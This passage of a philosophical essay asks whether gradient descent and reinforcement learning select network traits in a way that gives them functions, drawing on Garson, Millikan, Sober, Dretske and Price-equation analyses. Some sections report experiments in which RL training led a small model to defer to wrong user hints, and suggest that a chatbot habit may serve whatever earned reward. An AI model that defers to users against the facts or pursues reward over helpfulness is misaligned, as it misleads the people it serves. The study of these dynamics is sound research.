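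This is the kind of interaction Garson asks for, although B survives. Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, studied a case where the losing representations disappear. They trained small networks on clock arithmetic, which means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, such as 59. Networks usually learn to do this by arranging the numbers around a circle. Many circles are possible, because neighbours can differ by 1, 2 or some other amount. The network's random starting weights contain faint traces of all these circles, but only three to five survive training and the rest shrink almost to nothing. The training included strong weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, so a circle stays large only if the gradient keeps counteracting the decay.

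Circles that were stronger at the start survived more often, with a correlation of 0.85 between starting strength and survival rate. To check that starting strength was the cause, Ding and colleagues changed the strength of one circle before training. It survived nearly every time when they made it much stronger than the others, and rarely when they made it much weaker. More circles also survived when the network used more numbers to represent each input, which Ding and colleagues compare to an ecosystem with more resources supporting more species.

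This is a lot like several synapses competing for one muscle fibre. But the surviving circles weren't inherently better at arithmetic, because the different circles are equivalent ways of doing the same task. Their usefulness explains why any circles survived the weight decay, but these particular ones survived largely because of a lucky start, although a strong circle presumably also contributes more to the right answer than a faint one. The circles also cooperate. The network couldn't do the task with one circle, did poorly with two and made almost no errors with three. Ding and colleagues' equations for the circles' growth also still fitted well when they forced most of the interactions between pairs to zero. If few pairs really interact, the circles would be only weakly a population by Garson's linkage measure. Still, this is decent evidence that something like differential retention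 can happen during ordinary gradient descent, at least inside a very small network.

People sometimes look for better evidence of selection in Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin's lottery ticket hypothesis. Frankle and Carbin trained a network, removed all but the largest weights, reset the remaining ones to their original random values, and trained again. The smaller network, called a "winning ticket", often became as accurate as the full one without needing longer training. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), the evidence broadly supports the hypothesis, but researchers have made little progress in finding tickets without first training the full network. Frankle no longer thinks people should do research on lottery tickets.

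*Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* and its author's replies to comments explain why the hypothesis doesn't imply that training merely finds a finished winner that is already there, although its name suggests this. Removing weights changes what the remaining ones compute. A group of neurons that would respond to dogs once disconnected from the rest of the network may not respond to dogs while still connected, and then there is no dog detector for gradient descent to select.

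More recent work also suggests that training does not select ready-made winners. Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, used an artificial task in which they could measure how far a neuron's starting weights were from the feature it would eventually compute. The winning tickets were places that happened to start close to a final feature and interfered little with one another. As with the circles, this gave them a head start, but they were not yet working circuits. In earlier work on image recognition, random subsets of the weights had done worse than winning tickets, but *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) finds that in reinforcement learning on pre-trained language models, a large enough random subset reliably suffices. If almost any large subset can do the job, the one that does it was not selected for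 being better than the others.

A winning ticket learns the task when trained on its own, without the weights it supposedly competed with. The lottery experiments therefore show that a network's initial weights matter, but not that its parts had to compete.

### Supplying the answer and scoring attempts

In the mid-twentieth century, immunologists disagreed about how the body makes antibodies that fit an invader it has never met. One theory held that the invader pressed its own shape onto a pliable antibody. The other, which Niels Jerne put forward in 1955, held that the body already makes a huge variety of antibodies, and any that happen to fit then multiply. Jerne's theory turned out to be right. Garson mentions the episode because Gerald Edelman, one of the main champions of neural selection, had come from immunology. The two theories also help distinguish kinds of training, since a process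 can produce a good fit by instruction, as in the first theory, or by selection, as in Jerne's.

Supervised learning is closer to instruction, because the correct label helps determine how every weight changes. In AlexNet, the label fixes which of 1,000 categories should get the highest probability before the network produces any output. The categories could still be said to compete, since raising the probability of one lowers the others.

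Justine Kingsbury makes a similar point about people. She takes selection to be a repeated cycle in which variants make copies of themselves, and some are copied more than others because of how they interact with the environment. A pigeon that gets food by pecking a button may fit this description, since pecking becomes more frequent and scratching the floor doesn't. But it isn't clear that one peck is a copy of the last, because the same brain state may produce both. A gardener who tries different tomatoes and soils over several years may also fit, if one describes the case carefully enough. Much human learning doesn't fit, however. Someone can come to believe that Paris is the capital of France by reading it in a reliable book, without considering any other city. Kingsbury concludes that treating learning as selection can't explain the functions of learned beliefs in general. Garson agrees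 that an animal can learn without anything like selection, for example by imitating another animal.

Pre-training resembles the book, since the text supplies the right answer. Reinforcement learning is more like the pigeon. In a widely used method called GRPO, a language model writes several answers to the same question and the training program scores them all. The update then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. The competing answers all actually existed and received scores for what they contained. They also affect one another, both because the program compares each with the group and because the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to 1. The answers in such a group are about as closely linked as the synapses on a muscle fibre.

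The likeness extends to the mathematics. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) notes that some forms of reinforcement learning follow the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how types spread through a population:

rate of change of a type's share = share × (its payoff − the average payoff)

Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.2 and a reward of 1, while the wrong answers together have a probability of 0.8 and a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.2, so the right answer's share grows at a rate of 0.2 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.16, and the wrong answers' share falls at the same rate. In a small simulation with GRPO, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that the Price equation closely matched the spread of traits. However, *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* warns that this equation is only a form of accounting, not a separate law of evolution.

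The program discards the answers after the update, but the model keeps a disposition to give answers like the successful ones. Garson can accept this, since he describes the rat pressing its lever in the same way. He also holds that when learning reinforces one behaviour over another, the reinforced behaviour gets a function even if every change in the underlying synapses was Hebbian. So, leaving aside his restriction to biology, a model's habit of answering in a certain way could get a function from reinforcement learning even though its weights never competed. But one couldn't infer from this that any particular weight or circuit had that function.

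Millikan requires copying for a direct proper function, and the simpler method of training a model only on its own successful answers comes close to meeting that requirement. If a successful answer contains an unusual phrase, training on it makes the model slightly more likely to use that phrase. Had the answer contained a different phrase, the model would have become more likely to use that one instead. This fits Millikan's account of copying, so a way of reasoning that spread like this because it led to right answers might have a direct proper function even by her standards.

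### Doing without a population

Some philosophers think training already resembles natural selection closely enough to give networks functions. Goldstein and Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that combinations of weights which reduce error are more likely to remain, just as traits that increase fitness are. On their view, the function of a combination of weights is the part it plays in lowering the loss. They see a crucial difference, that mutations are random while gradient descent moves the weights towards lower loss, but they don't think it matters to theories that base content on function. They say that both processes optimise something, and that this gives a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

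They are probably right about randomness, and Garson also allows for selection among synapses that grew in a directed way. But directed change is different from a missing population, because someone could direct the variation among a thousand networks and still choose between them. Their appeal to optimisation also covers too much. A ball rolling around a bowl settles at the lowest point, which can be described mathematically as minimising its height. Being at the bottom isn't the ball's function, though, so something else has to distinguish the network from the ball.

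Butlin is more specific and identifies five elements that natural selection and learning share. The right-hand column of the table uses AlexNet as the example.

| Element | Natural selection | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| A thing whose features last or change | A population with its traits | The network with its combinations of weights |
| An environment | The organisms' surroundings | The labelled pictures |
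| Inputs | The conditions facing a new generation | One picture |
| Outputs | The effects of the organisms' traits | A probability for each category |
| Feedback | How many offspring the organisms leave | The difference from the correct label |

The first row suggests a reply to the population objection. On this mapping, the network corresponds to the whole population, not a single organism. Training changes one network over time, as natural selection changes one population, so it would be a mistake to look for other networks. A feature gets its function when feedback stabilises it, and its function is to do whatever led feedback to stabilise it. In the one-weight example this happens near w = 1.5, where the weight stops moving because it gives the right answer. If it gave a wrong one, the next step would change it.

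A trait spreads through a population because some organisms have it, others lack it, and the two groups leave different numbers of offspring. A single network contains nothing that corresponds to those organisms, a gap in the mapping that Butlin more or less admits when he says that the analogy isn't perfect. Training keeps changing the network until its outputs are right. That is enough for Shea, whose list of processes includes learning from feedback, but not for Garson. It also comes close to Wright's original theory, which faces the leaking-hose objection.

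Butlin therefore adds that learning from feedback builds up complex adaptations step by step and lets a system reach the same outcome under varying conditions. The hose and the ball do neither. The first point also bears on Bourrat's view that the functions of eroding rocks are trivial because erosion can't build on its improvements. Gradient descent has rivals only in the special cases above, but it builds on its improvements all the time. If accumulation is the main reason natural selection produces interesting functions, one could reasonably care more about accumulation than about rivals. This seems the best argument that ordinary training creates functions directly. But it is a proposal to widen the theory, and it doesn't show that gradient descent meets Garson's or Millikan's conditions.

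### Functions from the training procedure

Millikan's derived functions offer a way to avoid the dispute, since a chameleon's green pattern can have one without ever having competed with other patterns. A training program might have the function of producing weights that give a low loss on whatever data it receives. If someone then supplies labelled pictures, they determine what the weights need to do, just as the leaf the chameleon sits on determines its colour. The finished network would have the derived function of labelling pictures, even if training had gone slightly wrong and it mislabelled some of them. If so, the network's function doesn't depend on whether the program found the weights by trial or by calculation.

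But the training program can pass on a function only if it has one. Butlin observes that every real form of learning came from either natural selection or design by intelligent agents, and gradient descent came from design. Programmers also copy one another's training code because earlier versions produced networks that worked. The code therefore resembles one of Millikan's families and may have a function regardless of what a particular programmer intends. Yet, as with thermostats, people chose what to copy each time, and they did so because they wanted working networks.

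A drawback of treating a network's functions as derived is that the network may have only the purposes its designers gave it. Training does adjust the network in response to its errors, which nobody does with a thermostat. But if the network's functions are derived, these adjustments only fill in the details of what it is supposed to do, and its purpose still comes from people.

Another problem, raised by Garson, is that it can be hard to tell which mechanism a function comes from. Part of the human brain responds specially to written words in a language the person reads. Writing is so recent that natural selection probably didn't shape that area for reading, and Millikan would therefore have to say that its function is derived from the mechanism that produced it. But that mechanism could be one for recognising shapes, for communicating, or for picking up correlations of any kind. The same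 problem arises for a language model. The optimiser makes its weights as a way of lowering the loss, and the company's whole training process makes the same weights as a way of getting a useful assistant. Roloff's rule is that a product inherits only the functions its producer performs by making it, which doesn't settle whether the weights get their function from the optimiser or from the whole training process.

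The two routes can also lead to conflicting functions, as in Garson's example of drug addiction. On his view, taking a drug gets the function of releasing dopamine in the brain, because the dopamine reinforces that behaviour over others. But the brain's reward system evolved to reinforce things like eating and mating. A chatbot's functions could conflict in a similar way. Its training as a whole may have the function of producing a helpful assistant, while a habit that reinforcement learning favoured has the function of doing whatever earned the reward, even if that never helped anyone.

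## Separating what training selects for from what comes along with it

*On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* (Artiga 2011) describes a child's toy that the philosopher Elliott Sober used to explain an ambiguity in the word "selection". The toy is a cylinder with three levels. The layers between the levels have holes, and the holes in the upper layer are bigger. Inside are small red balls, medium-sized blue balls and large yellow balls. If you shake the toy, all the red balls end up at the bottom. Every ball there is both small and red, so there has been selection *of* small balls and selection *of* red balls. But there has been selection *for* smallness only, because a small green ball would also have reached the bottom and a large red one wouldn't have.

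*Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Sober 2008) defines "selection of" and "selection for" a trait in living things. There is selection of a trait if individuals with it have higher average fitness than those without it. There is selection for a trait if having it *causes* individuals to survive and reproduce better. Animals whose hearts pumped blood also had hearts that made a thumping sound, but only the pumping helped them survive and reproduce, so there was selection of both traits but selection for pumping alone.

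Selected effects theories need the causal notion of "selection for" because they start by assuming, as Bourrat puts it, that a trait's function is what it has been selected for. If selection of a trait were enough, thumping would be a function of the heart, and weighing the bear down would be a function of a polar bear's thick coat, since a coat that warm has to be heavy. So if training does select, we have to ask which traits became more common because of what they contributed.

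Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini argued in a 2010 book that natural selection can't favour one of two traits that always occur together. Selection has no mind, they reasoned, so it can't have favoured the heart's pumping over its thumping. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, replies that selection doesn't need a mind to do this, because one trait can cause an effect even if the other always accompanies it. If scotch on the rocks makes you tipsy, the whisky is the cause, even if you have never drunk it without ice. Biologists can test the traits separately, as you could test the whisky and the ice. When two genes always occur together, they can disable one, then the other, then both, and see how the animals do.

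In an earlier paper that Sober quotes, Fodor described a version of the toy in which only round marbles fit through the holes, and all the round marbles are red. He accepted that this toy selects for shape and not for colour, because the way it works determines which trait it selects for. We often know how the grading works in reinforcement learning too. If a program gives a model 1 point for the right letter and 0 for anything else, politeness can't earn a point directly. But it doesn't follow that training selected only for right letters. Other traits of an answer might help the model reach the right letter, and those traits would also cause the reward.

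### How an unrewarded habit can spread

A version of the Price equation describes how any trait changes during training. The earlier example of eroding rocks used only the equation's selection term. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, by Adil Soubki, Elizabeth Tan and Miles Cranmer, derives the whole equation for a model that is learning.

The population is all possible question-answer pairs. Let *p* be a pair's probability before a training step and *p′* its probability after it. The weighting *ω* is *p′* / *p*, so an answer that becomes 20 per cent more likely has a weighting of 1.2. Let *s* be the pair's score for some trait, such as deference, scored 1 if the answer defers to the user and 0 if it doesn't. E is the average over all pairs, weighted by their old probabilities *p*.

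1. The average trait before the step is E[*s*].
2. If the pair's score after the step is *s* + Δ*s*, the new average is E[*ω*(*s* + Δ*s*)], because each new probability is *ω* times the old one.
3. Subtracting the old average gives E[*ωs*] − E[*s*] + E[*ω*Δ*s*].
4. The new probabilities add up to 1, so E[*ω*] = 1. We can therefore write the first two terms as E[*ωs*] − E[*ω*]E[*s*], which is the covariance of *ω* and *s*.

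The result is

change in the average trait = Cov(*ω*, *s*) + E[*ω*Δ*s*]

The covariance is the selection term. It is positive when answers with more of the trait tend to gain probability. The other term, transmission, covers changes in the score of a given answer. It is zero for any trait that depends only on the text, since a deferential answer is just as deferential whichever version of the model produced it.

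Suppose a model gives four kinds of answers, and a training step multiplies the probability of correct answers by 1.2 and that of wrong answers by 0.8.

| Kind of answer | Before | Weighting | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and deferential | 0.40 | 1.2 | 0.48 |
| Correct only | 0.10 | 1.2 | 0.12 |
| Deferential only | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| Neither | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.32 |

The share of correct answers rises from 0.50 to 0.60. The share of deferential answers also rises, from 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50 to 0.48 + 0.08 = 0.56, although the step did not depend on whether answers were deferential. The covariance gives the same increase of 0.06, since E[*ωs*] = 0.4 × 1.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.56 and 0.56 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.06. If training continued this way until no wrong answers remained, 80 per cent of answers would be deferential, because four in five correct answers are deferential.

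Training can produce a trait it doesn't select for because that trait comes along with one it does select for. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer call this "trait hitchhiking", after genetic hitchhiking, in which a useless gene spreads because it sits close to a useful one on a chromosome.

### Hitchhiking in trained models

The simplest experiment used a table of probabilities instead of a network, with 512 questions and 16 possible answers to each. Every answer had a hidden quality, which alone determined its chance of earning a reward. Each answer also either had or lacked a trait, and the experimenters varied how strongly the trait correlated with quality. Over 2,000 updates with GRPO, a method that scores a group of answers against one another, the trait became more common where it correlated with high quality and less common where it correlated with low quality. The Price equation matched these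 changes exactly, which was guaranteed because every probability was known.

Real language models have too many possible answers to list, so Soubki and colleagues estimated the covariance from samples. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic with four options. In five conditions, each question came with a hint from the user, such as "My guess is B." The hint was right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the condition. A sixth condition had no hints. They ran each condition three times, with 100 updates per run. They rewarded the model for choosing the right letter, whether or not it matched the hint.

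To test for deference, they gave the model 512 other questions, each in two versions with different wrong hints. They measured how much more often it chose a particular wrong answer when the user had suggested that answer. A model that ignores hints scores 0, and one that always copies them scores 1.

The model ended up following almost every wrong hint in one of the three runs where training hints were right 50 per cent of the time, in two of the three at 75 per cent, and in two of the three at 90 per cent. The effect of a hint stayed near zero when training hints were right 10 or 25 per cent of the time, and when there were none. The models trained without hints did learn the arithmetic, and got 99 per cent of questions right when shown no hint. The estimated change in deference, averaged over the three runs, was always within 0.016 of the measured change.

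They also tracked traits inside a model, using a sparse autoencoder, which is a second network that breaks a model's internal activity down into many features, each active only some of the time. They applied one to a middle layer of Qwen3.5-2B-Base while training that model on school mathematics problems. They followed fifteen of the autoencoder's 32,768 features: five that had been associated with right answers before training, five with wrong answers, and five with neither. They trained only the layers after the one they were measuring, so that a given text would always activate the features to the same degree and the transmission term would be zero.

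Over 20 updates, features that had been associated with right answers generally became more active, and those associated with wrong answers became less active. Most of the change came in the first three to five updates, though the model's accuracy kept improving after that. The estimated and measured changes between updates had a correlation of 0.98.

Training all the layers gave less simple results. Over the first three updates, answers that activated one of the features gained probability, which by itself would have raised the feature's average activity by about 0.10. But the same text now activated the feature less, which lowered the average by about 0.15. The feature therefore became less active overall in all three runs, even though the selection term favoured it. A few answers carried nearly all the weight in the original estimates, which made them unreliable, but fresh samples gave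 the same signs. Anyone who looked only at the average would have concluded that training was selecting against the feature.

### Why a close match is not evidence of selection

These matches don't show that training is a selection process in the philosophers' sense. The derivation assumes only that probabilities add up to 1 and that any answer possible after the training step was possible before it. The equation would still hold if a programmer deleted the model and replaced it with an unrelated one that could give the same answers. Each answer would have a probability under the old model and another under the new one, and their ratio would be *ω*. A close match shows that the experimenters sampled enough answers and calculated correctly.

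Soubki and colleagues accept this, describing the Price equation as a way of accounting for changes that have already happened, since calculating *ω* requires the model from after the update. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* warns that explanations become circular if we call something fit only after seeing that it lasted. Natural selection also requires heritable variation in a population, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* notes, and the Price equation doesn't help show whether training involves such a population.

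We also can't tell from the covariance which trait earned the reward. In the worked example, both correctness and deference have a positive covariance with *ω*. If the step had favoured deferential answers, whether right or wrong, both covariances would still have been positive, with the figures swapped. Nor can we always identify the cause by picking the trait with the larger covariance, because traits can be measured in different units. Suppose correct answers are on average 20 words longer than wrong ones. Then the original step adds 2 words to the average answer and raises correctness by 0.1, and it makes no sense to ask which of these is bigger.

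A covariance of zero doesn't rule out selection either. Jeler's *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural selection* discusses a case of Sober's in which one type of animal is more vulnerable to disease and the other to predators. The losses balance exactly, so neither type spreads, yet disease is selecting for one trait and predators for another. Similarly, a habit of checking every step might save a model from errors on some problems and make it run out of space on others. The average reward might not change, even though the habit affected the reward on every problem.

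Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common, so that developers can address the causes of unwanted traits.

### When training follows the replicator equation

The Price equation doesn't explain why some answers become more probable. The replicator equation would, because under it a type's share grows only if its fitness is above average. If training followed that equation, it would look much more like selection.

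Some training methods come close to following the replicator equation, a standard model of natural selection. A language model converts a raw score, or logit, for each option into a probability by raising *e* to the power of the score and dividing by the sum of these results for all options. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives how policy gradient, a basic method of reinforcement learning, changes the logits in a simple game. Each logit changes by the option's probability times the difference between the option's value and the average value. The same expression appears in the replicator equation, where it gives the change in the probability instead.

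To see why that exception matters, suppose the right answer can be phrased in two ways, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and wrong answers have the remaining 0.6. Right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, so the average reward is 0.4. The expression equals 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for the first phrasing and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for the second.

- Under the replicator equation, these are rates of change in probability. Both phrasings grow by the same proportion, so the first stays three times as common as the second.
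- Under policy gradient with a step size of 1, these are additions to the logits. They multiply the two probabilities by about 1.20 and 1.06, before the rescaling that makes everything add up to 1. The first phrasing is now about 3.4 times as common as the second.

The two phrasings earned exactly the same reward, and the first gained on the second only because it was more common to begin with. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, prove that this happens generally in an idealised model of such training. Ways of answering that earn less than the best one die out, but among those that tie for best, any initial lead keeps growing. So even if one phrasing has nearly replaced the other by the end of training, we can't infer that training selected for it.

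A variant called the natural gradient removes this effect by adjusting each step for how far it moves the probabilities. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) shows that the natural gradient matches the replicator equation when each option has its own logit. But a language model's whole answers share the same weights instead of having separate logits, so making one answer more likely also changes the probabilities of others, including some the model never produced.

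PPO, which is widely used for language models, takes the form of the replicator equation if its steps are assumed to be infinitely small, according to *Wasserstein Flow Meets Replicator Dynamics* (2021). Even then, the payoffs are the training program's estimates of how good each action is, which may be wrong. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* cautions against extending the equation to independent Q-learning, in which several systems each learn the value of their own actions.

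The equation also leaves out chance. Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi point out that replicator analyses often use averages that remove the randomness of training, and so give only the general trend. That trend can miss large differences between runs. In the runs with arithmetic hints, when the hints were right half the time, one model came to follow nearly all of them and two didn't, under the same reward.

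### Changing what goes with what

The best way to find out which trait earned the reward is to break the link between them and train again. In the worked example, most deferential answers were correct. Suppose we switch to questions where users are usually mistaken, so that the four probabilities, in the order of the table, are 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. The same weightings now lower deference from 0.50 to 0.44. Correctness rises by 0.10 in both cases. If deference had been earning the reward itself, it would have risen in both cases too. (Where two properties never came apart in training, there is no such contrast to look at.)

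Soubki and colleagues did much the same by varying how often the hints were right. Deference didn't spread in runs where the hints were right 25 per cent of the time, which is no better than guessing at random among four options. So the reward wasn't favouring agreement with the user for its own sake.

It's less clear that deference was only a hitchhiker in the other runs. A trait was counted as a hitchhiker if the reward function didn't explicitly target it and it spread or declined because of shifts in probability between answers. Sober asks instead whether the trait *caused* success. Copying hints that are right 90 per cent of the time causes a model to get 90 per cent of its answers right. By Sober's definition there was selection for copying, and a selected effects theorist could say that copying has the function of producing right answers. The trait in the table of probabilities, by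 contrast, did not contribute to the reward and only happened to go with quality.

The worked example could be either kind of case. The model may often be right because it defers to users who know the answer. Or the model and users may both get the easy questions right, and so agree without the model relying on users. The probabilities and the covariance would be the same in both cases.

The paper's illustration from biology has this ambiguity. Male long-tailed widowbirds have tail feathers about half a metre long, and Soubki and colleagues present the tail as a trait that accompanies success without causing it. But in the 1982 experiment they cite, a researcher glued extra feathers onto some males, and those males mated more successfully. That is good evidence of selection for long tails, even though a long tail didn't help a male hold his territory.

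Barzdukas and colleagues carried out a cleaner test with two invented characters, Alice and Bob. They labelled each of a set of multiple-choice questions either A or B, and first trained a small language model to answer them in character. Responses beginning "I am Alice" gave the correct answer to questions labelled A and a refusal to those labelled B, while responses beginning "I am Bob" did the reverse. After this training, the model used each name about half the time.

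Then they used reinforcement learning on the A questions alone, rewarding only correct answers. After this training, the model began almost every answer with "I am Alice". Its accuracy on A questions rose from 40 to 63 per cent, and its accuracy on B questions fell from 40 per cent to zero, though the questions were identical apart from the label. When they trained on the B questions instead, the model answered as Bob.

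By Sober's definition, training on A questions selected for the opening "I am Alice", even though the name looks like a hitchhiker. Changing "Alice" to "Bob" in a finished answer would not change its reward, and the same reward favoured opposite names depending on the training set. But a language model chooses each word in light of the words before it, so the name affected the rest of the answer. When Barzdukas and colleagues supplied the opening words themselves, the model went on to answer A questions correctly after "I am Alice" and to refuse after "I am Bob". The opening therefore helped to cause the reward on A questions through the words that followed it, just as pumping helps an animal only through the oxygen that reaches its tissues.

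## Finding internal indicators that learning has put to use

The words "I am Alice" appear in a model's answers, where anyone can count or change them. Most of what training shapes is inside the network, in the activity of unlabelled units. If training gives some of those internal states functions, we need to find out which states have them and what the functions are. Fred Dretske's 1988 book *Explaining Behavior* offers a way to do this with its idea of recruitment, in which learning gives a state control over behaviour *because* of what the state indicates.

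### How a signal gets a job

Dretske's theory starts with indicators, which are states that reliably occur with some other condition. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, give the example of an unusually wide fifth ring in a tree trunk, which indicates that the tree grew well in its fifth year. If the tree stood in dry country, the ring also indicates that the year was wet, but it doesn't have the function of indicating either condition. Indicators are very common, and each usually indicates several things at once.

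Ludwig reports a strict version of the definition, which requires the condition to be certain given the indicator and some fixed background facts. Lockery and Stich require only a strong correlation. The strict version would exclude almost everything in a neural network, so anyone applying the theory to networks needs the looser one.

An indicator gets a job through the way it is wired up. What matters is therefore the structuring cause of a behaviour, such as the person who connected a thermostat to the heater, and not the triggering cause, such as a drop in temperature. Dretske wanted cases where the structuring cause is the fact that a state indicates something. Butlin illustrates this with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Before it learns anything, the bird's visual system already goes into a certain state when red pellets are in view. The bird pecks at various things as it explores,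 and the red pellets turn out to taste good. A connection forms between the visual state and pecking, so that the bird comes to peck at red pellets in particular. As Butlin sets them out, the conditions that the bird meets are:

1. Some type of internal state goes with a feature of the environment.
2. The system learns to produce some type of output when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because the state goes with that feature.

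The last condition excludes most of the bird's internal states. When the bird first pecks a red pellet, its head contains many other states, including some that go with the time of day or an itch. These don't end up controlling the pecking, because food doesn't depend on them. Learning has recruited the visual state to control the pecking, so that state now has the function of indicating red pellets. It keeps this function even if it later goes wrong. If someone scatters red beads and the bird pecks at them, its visual state is in error, whereas a tree ring that is wide for some unusual reason isn't in error about anything.

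Dretske's larger aim was to show that what a belief means can explain what an animal does. Ludwig objects that the state gets its function, and therefore its meaning, only once it already causes the pecking. The earlier correlation set up that connection, so the function can't have done so. This objection seems right, and it is a serious problem for a theory of why people act as they do. But the state can still have a function, just as hearts do even though their function didn't bring about their selection.

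### Why the learner has to do the wiring

The two-metal strip in a thermostat comes close to meeting the conditions. It indicates the temperature, and that is why it is part of the heater's circuit. But an engineer connected it, and the thermostat learned nothing. Lockery and Stich point out that the explanation therefore depends on a person's beliefs and goals, which are what Dretske was trying to explain. He needed cases where a state gets wired up because of what it indicates, without anybody noticing that it would be useful.

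Dennett (1991) raised an important challenge in *Ways of Establishing Harmony*. According to Butlin, he saw no clear reason why the link between condition, state and behaviour has to come from learning when evolution or design could establish the same link. Butlin considers two replies.

One reply is that plants and simple gadgets would otherwise count as agents. The scarlet gilia, a wildflower Dretske used as an example, changes the colour of its flowers at the height of summer, so something in it must correlate with the season and cause the change. It would be odd to say that thought governs the plant's behaviour. Butlin finds this reply simple but unsatisfying, and it does seem to restate the intuition that Dennett was asking about. The other reply is that an agent should be somewhat independent of the information that went into its original form, which a thermostat is not. Butlin thinks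 a full defence would need more.

*Making a Thinking Robot* (Grundy, 1991), a Stanford student thesis with Dretske's name on its title page, explains a further argument of Dretske's using the example of a boy called Jed. Jed was born with an extreme fear of heights but has never discovered it because he has always lived in flat country. The fear helped his ancestors stay in the trees, but nothing in Jed's own life explains why his knees will shake at the top of a skyscraper. Grundy compares the fear to a dog's habit of walking in circles before lying down on the living-room carpet. On Dretske's view, a belief is a state whose meaning explains the behaviour of the system it belongs to, but the meaning of Jed's inherited fear explains at most what happened to his ancestors.

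The argument has some force for beliefs, but much less for functions. Jed's reaction to heights surely has the function of preventing falls, just as his heart has the function of pumping. So one can accept that an internal state got its function from evolution or design and still ask, as Dretske did, whether the system's own history put the state to use. This is worth asking about a trained network because, if not, its states have only the functions its makers gave them.

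Butlin reports that Dretske (1993), in *Can intelligence be artificial?*, denied that genuine artificial intelligence is possible, because real intelligence has to be a product of learning and no product of learning is artificial. Butlin finds this surprising, because Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* mentions learning in connectionist systems, the neural networks of the 1980s. The argument appears to conflate the network with its connections. Engineers make the network, the training program and the collection of examples, but they don't choose which internal state will control which output. If "artificial" describes the network, an artificial thing can learn. If it describes only connections that somebody deliberately made, Dretske's conclusion is true, and trained networks aren't a counterexample because nobody deliberately made their connections.

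*Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993), a reply published alongside his paper, raises a different objection to the learning requirement. It distinguishes between a system acquiring a new state and an existing state coming to represent something, and suggests that engineers could load a machine with states "destined" to become representations later.

Grundy concluded that a robot could qualify if it learned in the right way, and he named parallel distributed networks as a likely candidate. He had programmed a robot called Flakey to follow walls, keeping within a fixed minimum and maximum distance. A program that adjusted those distances after each collision would improve Flakey's performance, but Grundy counted this as habituation, not the right kind of learning, because the robot "can change its parameters, but not its approach". Gradient descent also changes only parameters.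 But Flakey's sonar controls its steering from the start, whatever the distance settings, whereas changing a network's weights can allow a state to control the output when it previously did not.

### The panda state in AlexNet

Butlin's test case is the image classifier AlexNet. He goes through the conditions roughly as follows. After some training, certain patterns of activity inside the network will go with certain kinds of picture, and one of them may go with pictures of pandas. That pattern leads the network to give "panda" a high probability. And it does so because the pattern goes with pandas, since weights that let it produce "panda" outputs earn good feedback and tend to stay. So AlexNet meets all of Dretske's conditions. (Butlin takes this to show that the conditions are too weak for agency, because AlexNet has no goals.)

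Butlin bases this argument on how training works and doesn't report having looked for the pattern. But a small example shows that the argument is sound for connections into the output. In the example, a classifier has two internal states, one active when a picture contains a panda and the other when it contains grass. Neither state affects the output yet, so the classifier gives every picture a 0.5 probability of being a panda. The error is the right answer (1 for a panda, 0 otherwise) minus that probability.

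| Picture | Panda state | Grass state | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda on grass | 1 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Panda indoors | 1 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Cow on grass | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Cow indoors | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

With the loss that classifiers usually use, gradient descent changes the weight from a state to the output by the step size times the average of error × state. With a step size of 1:

- The panda state's weight changes by (0.5 + 0.5 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.25.
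- The grass state's weight changes by (0.5 + 0 − 0.5 + 0) / 4 = 0.

The panda state now has some control over the output, and the classifier gives pictures of pandas a probability of about 0.56. If we instead train the classifier to detect grass, using the same pictures and states, the errors become +0.5, −0.5, +0.5 and −0.5, the panda state's weight stays at 0, and the grass state's weight becomes 0.25. Whether a state gains control depends on what it correlates with, as Dretske's last condition requires. But the formula also shows that both states would have gained exactly the same control if every panda in the collection had been on grass and every cow indoors.

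The bird got food because it pecked, whereas AlexNet receives the correct label no matter what it does. In this respect, AlexNet's training is closer to that of Pavlov's dogs, which got meat powder after the bell whatever they did, than to that of a rat that gets food only if it presses a lever. Lockery and Stich discuss both animal cases and argue that Dretske's account covers both kinds of conditioning and fits what was then known of the underlying physiology. It is therefore hard to exclude AlexNet on this ground without also excluding the dogs. Lockery and Stich also think the account is a poor model of human thought, which is a reason not to read too much into a network's meeting it.

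### From conditions to tests

In a real network, nobody knows in advance which states correspond to what. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reviews how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about representation, and separates four easily confused things: a state may carry information about something, the information may be useful for the system's task, it may be in a format that later stages could easily read, and the system may actually use it. For example, a rat in a maze might have a state that records the texture of the walls in an easily readable format but doesn't affect where the rat goes.

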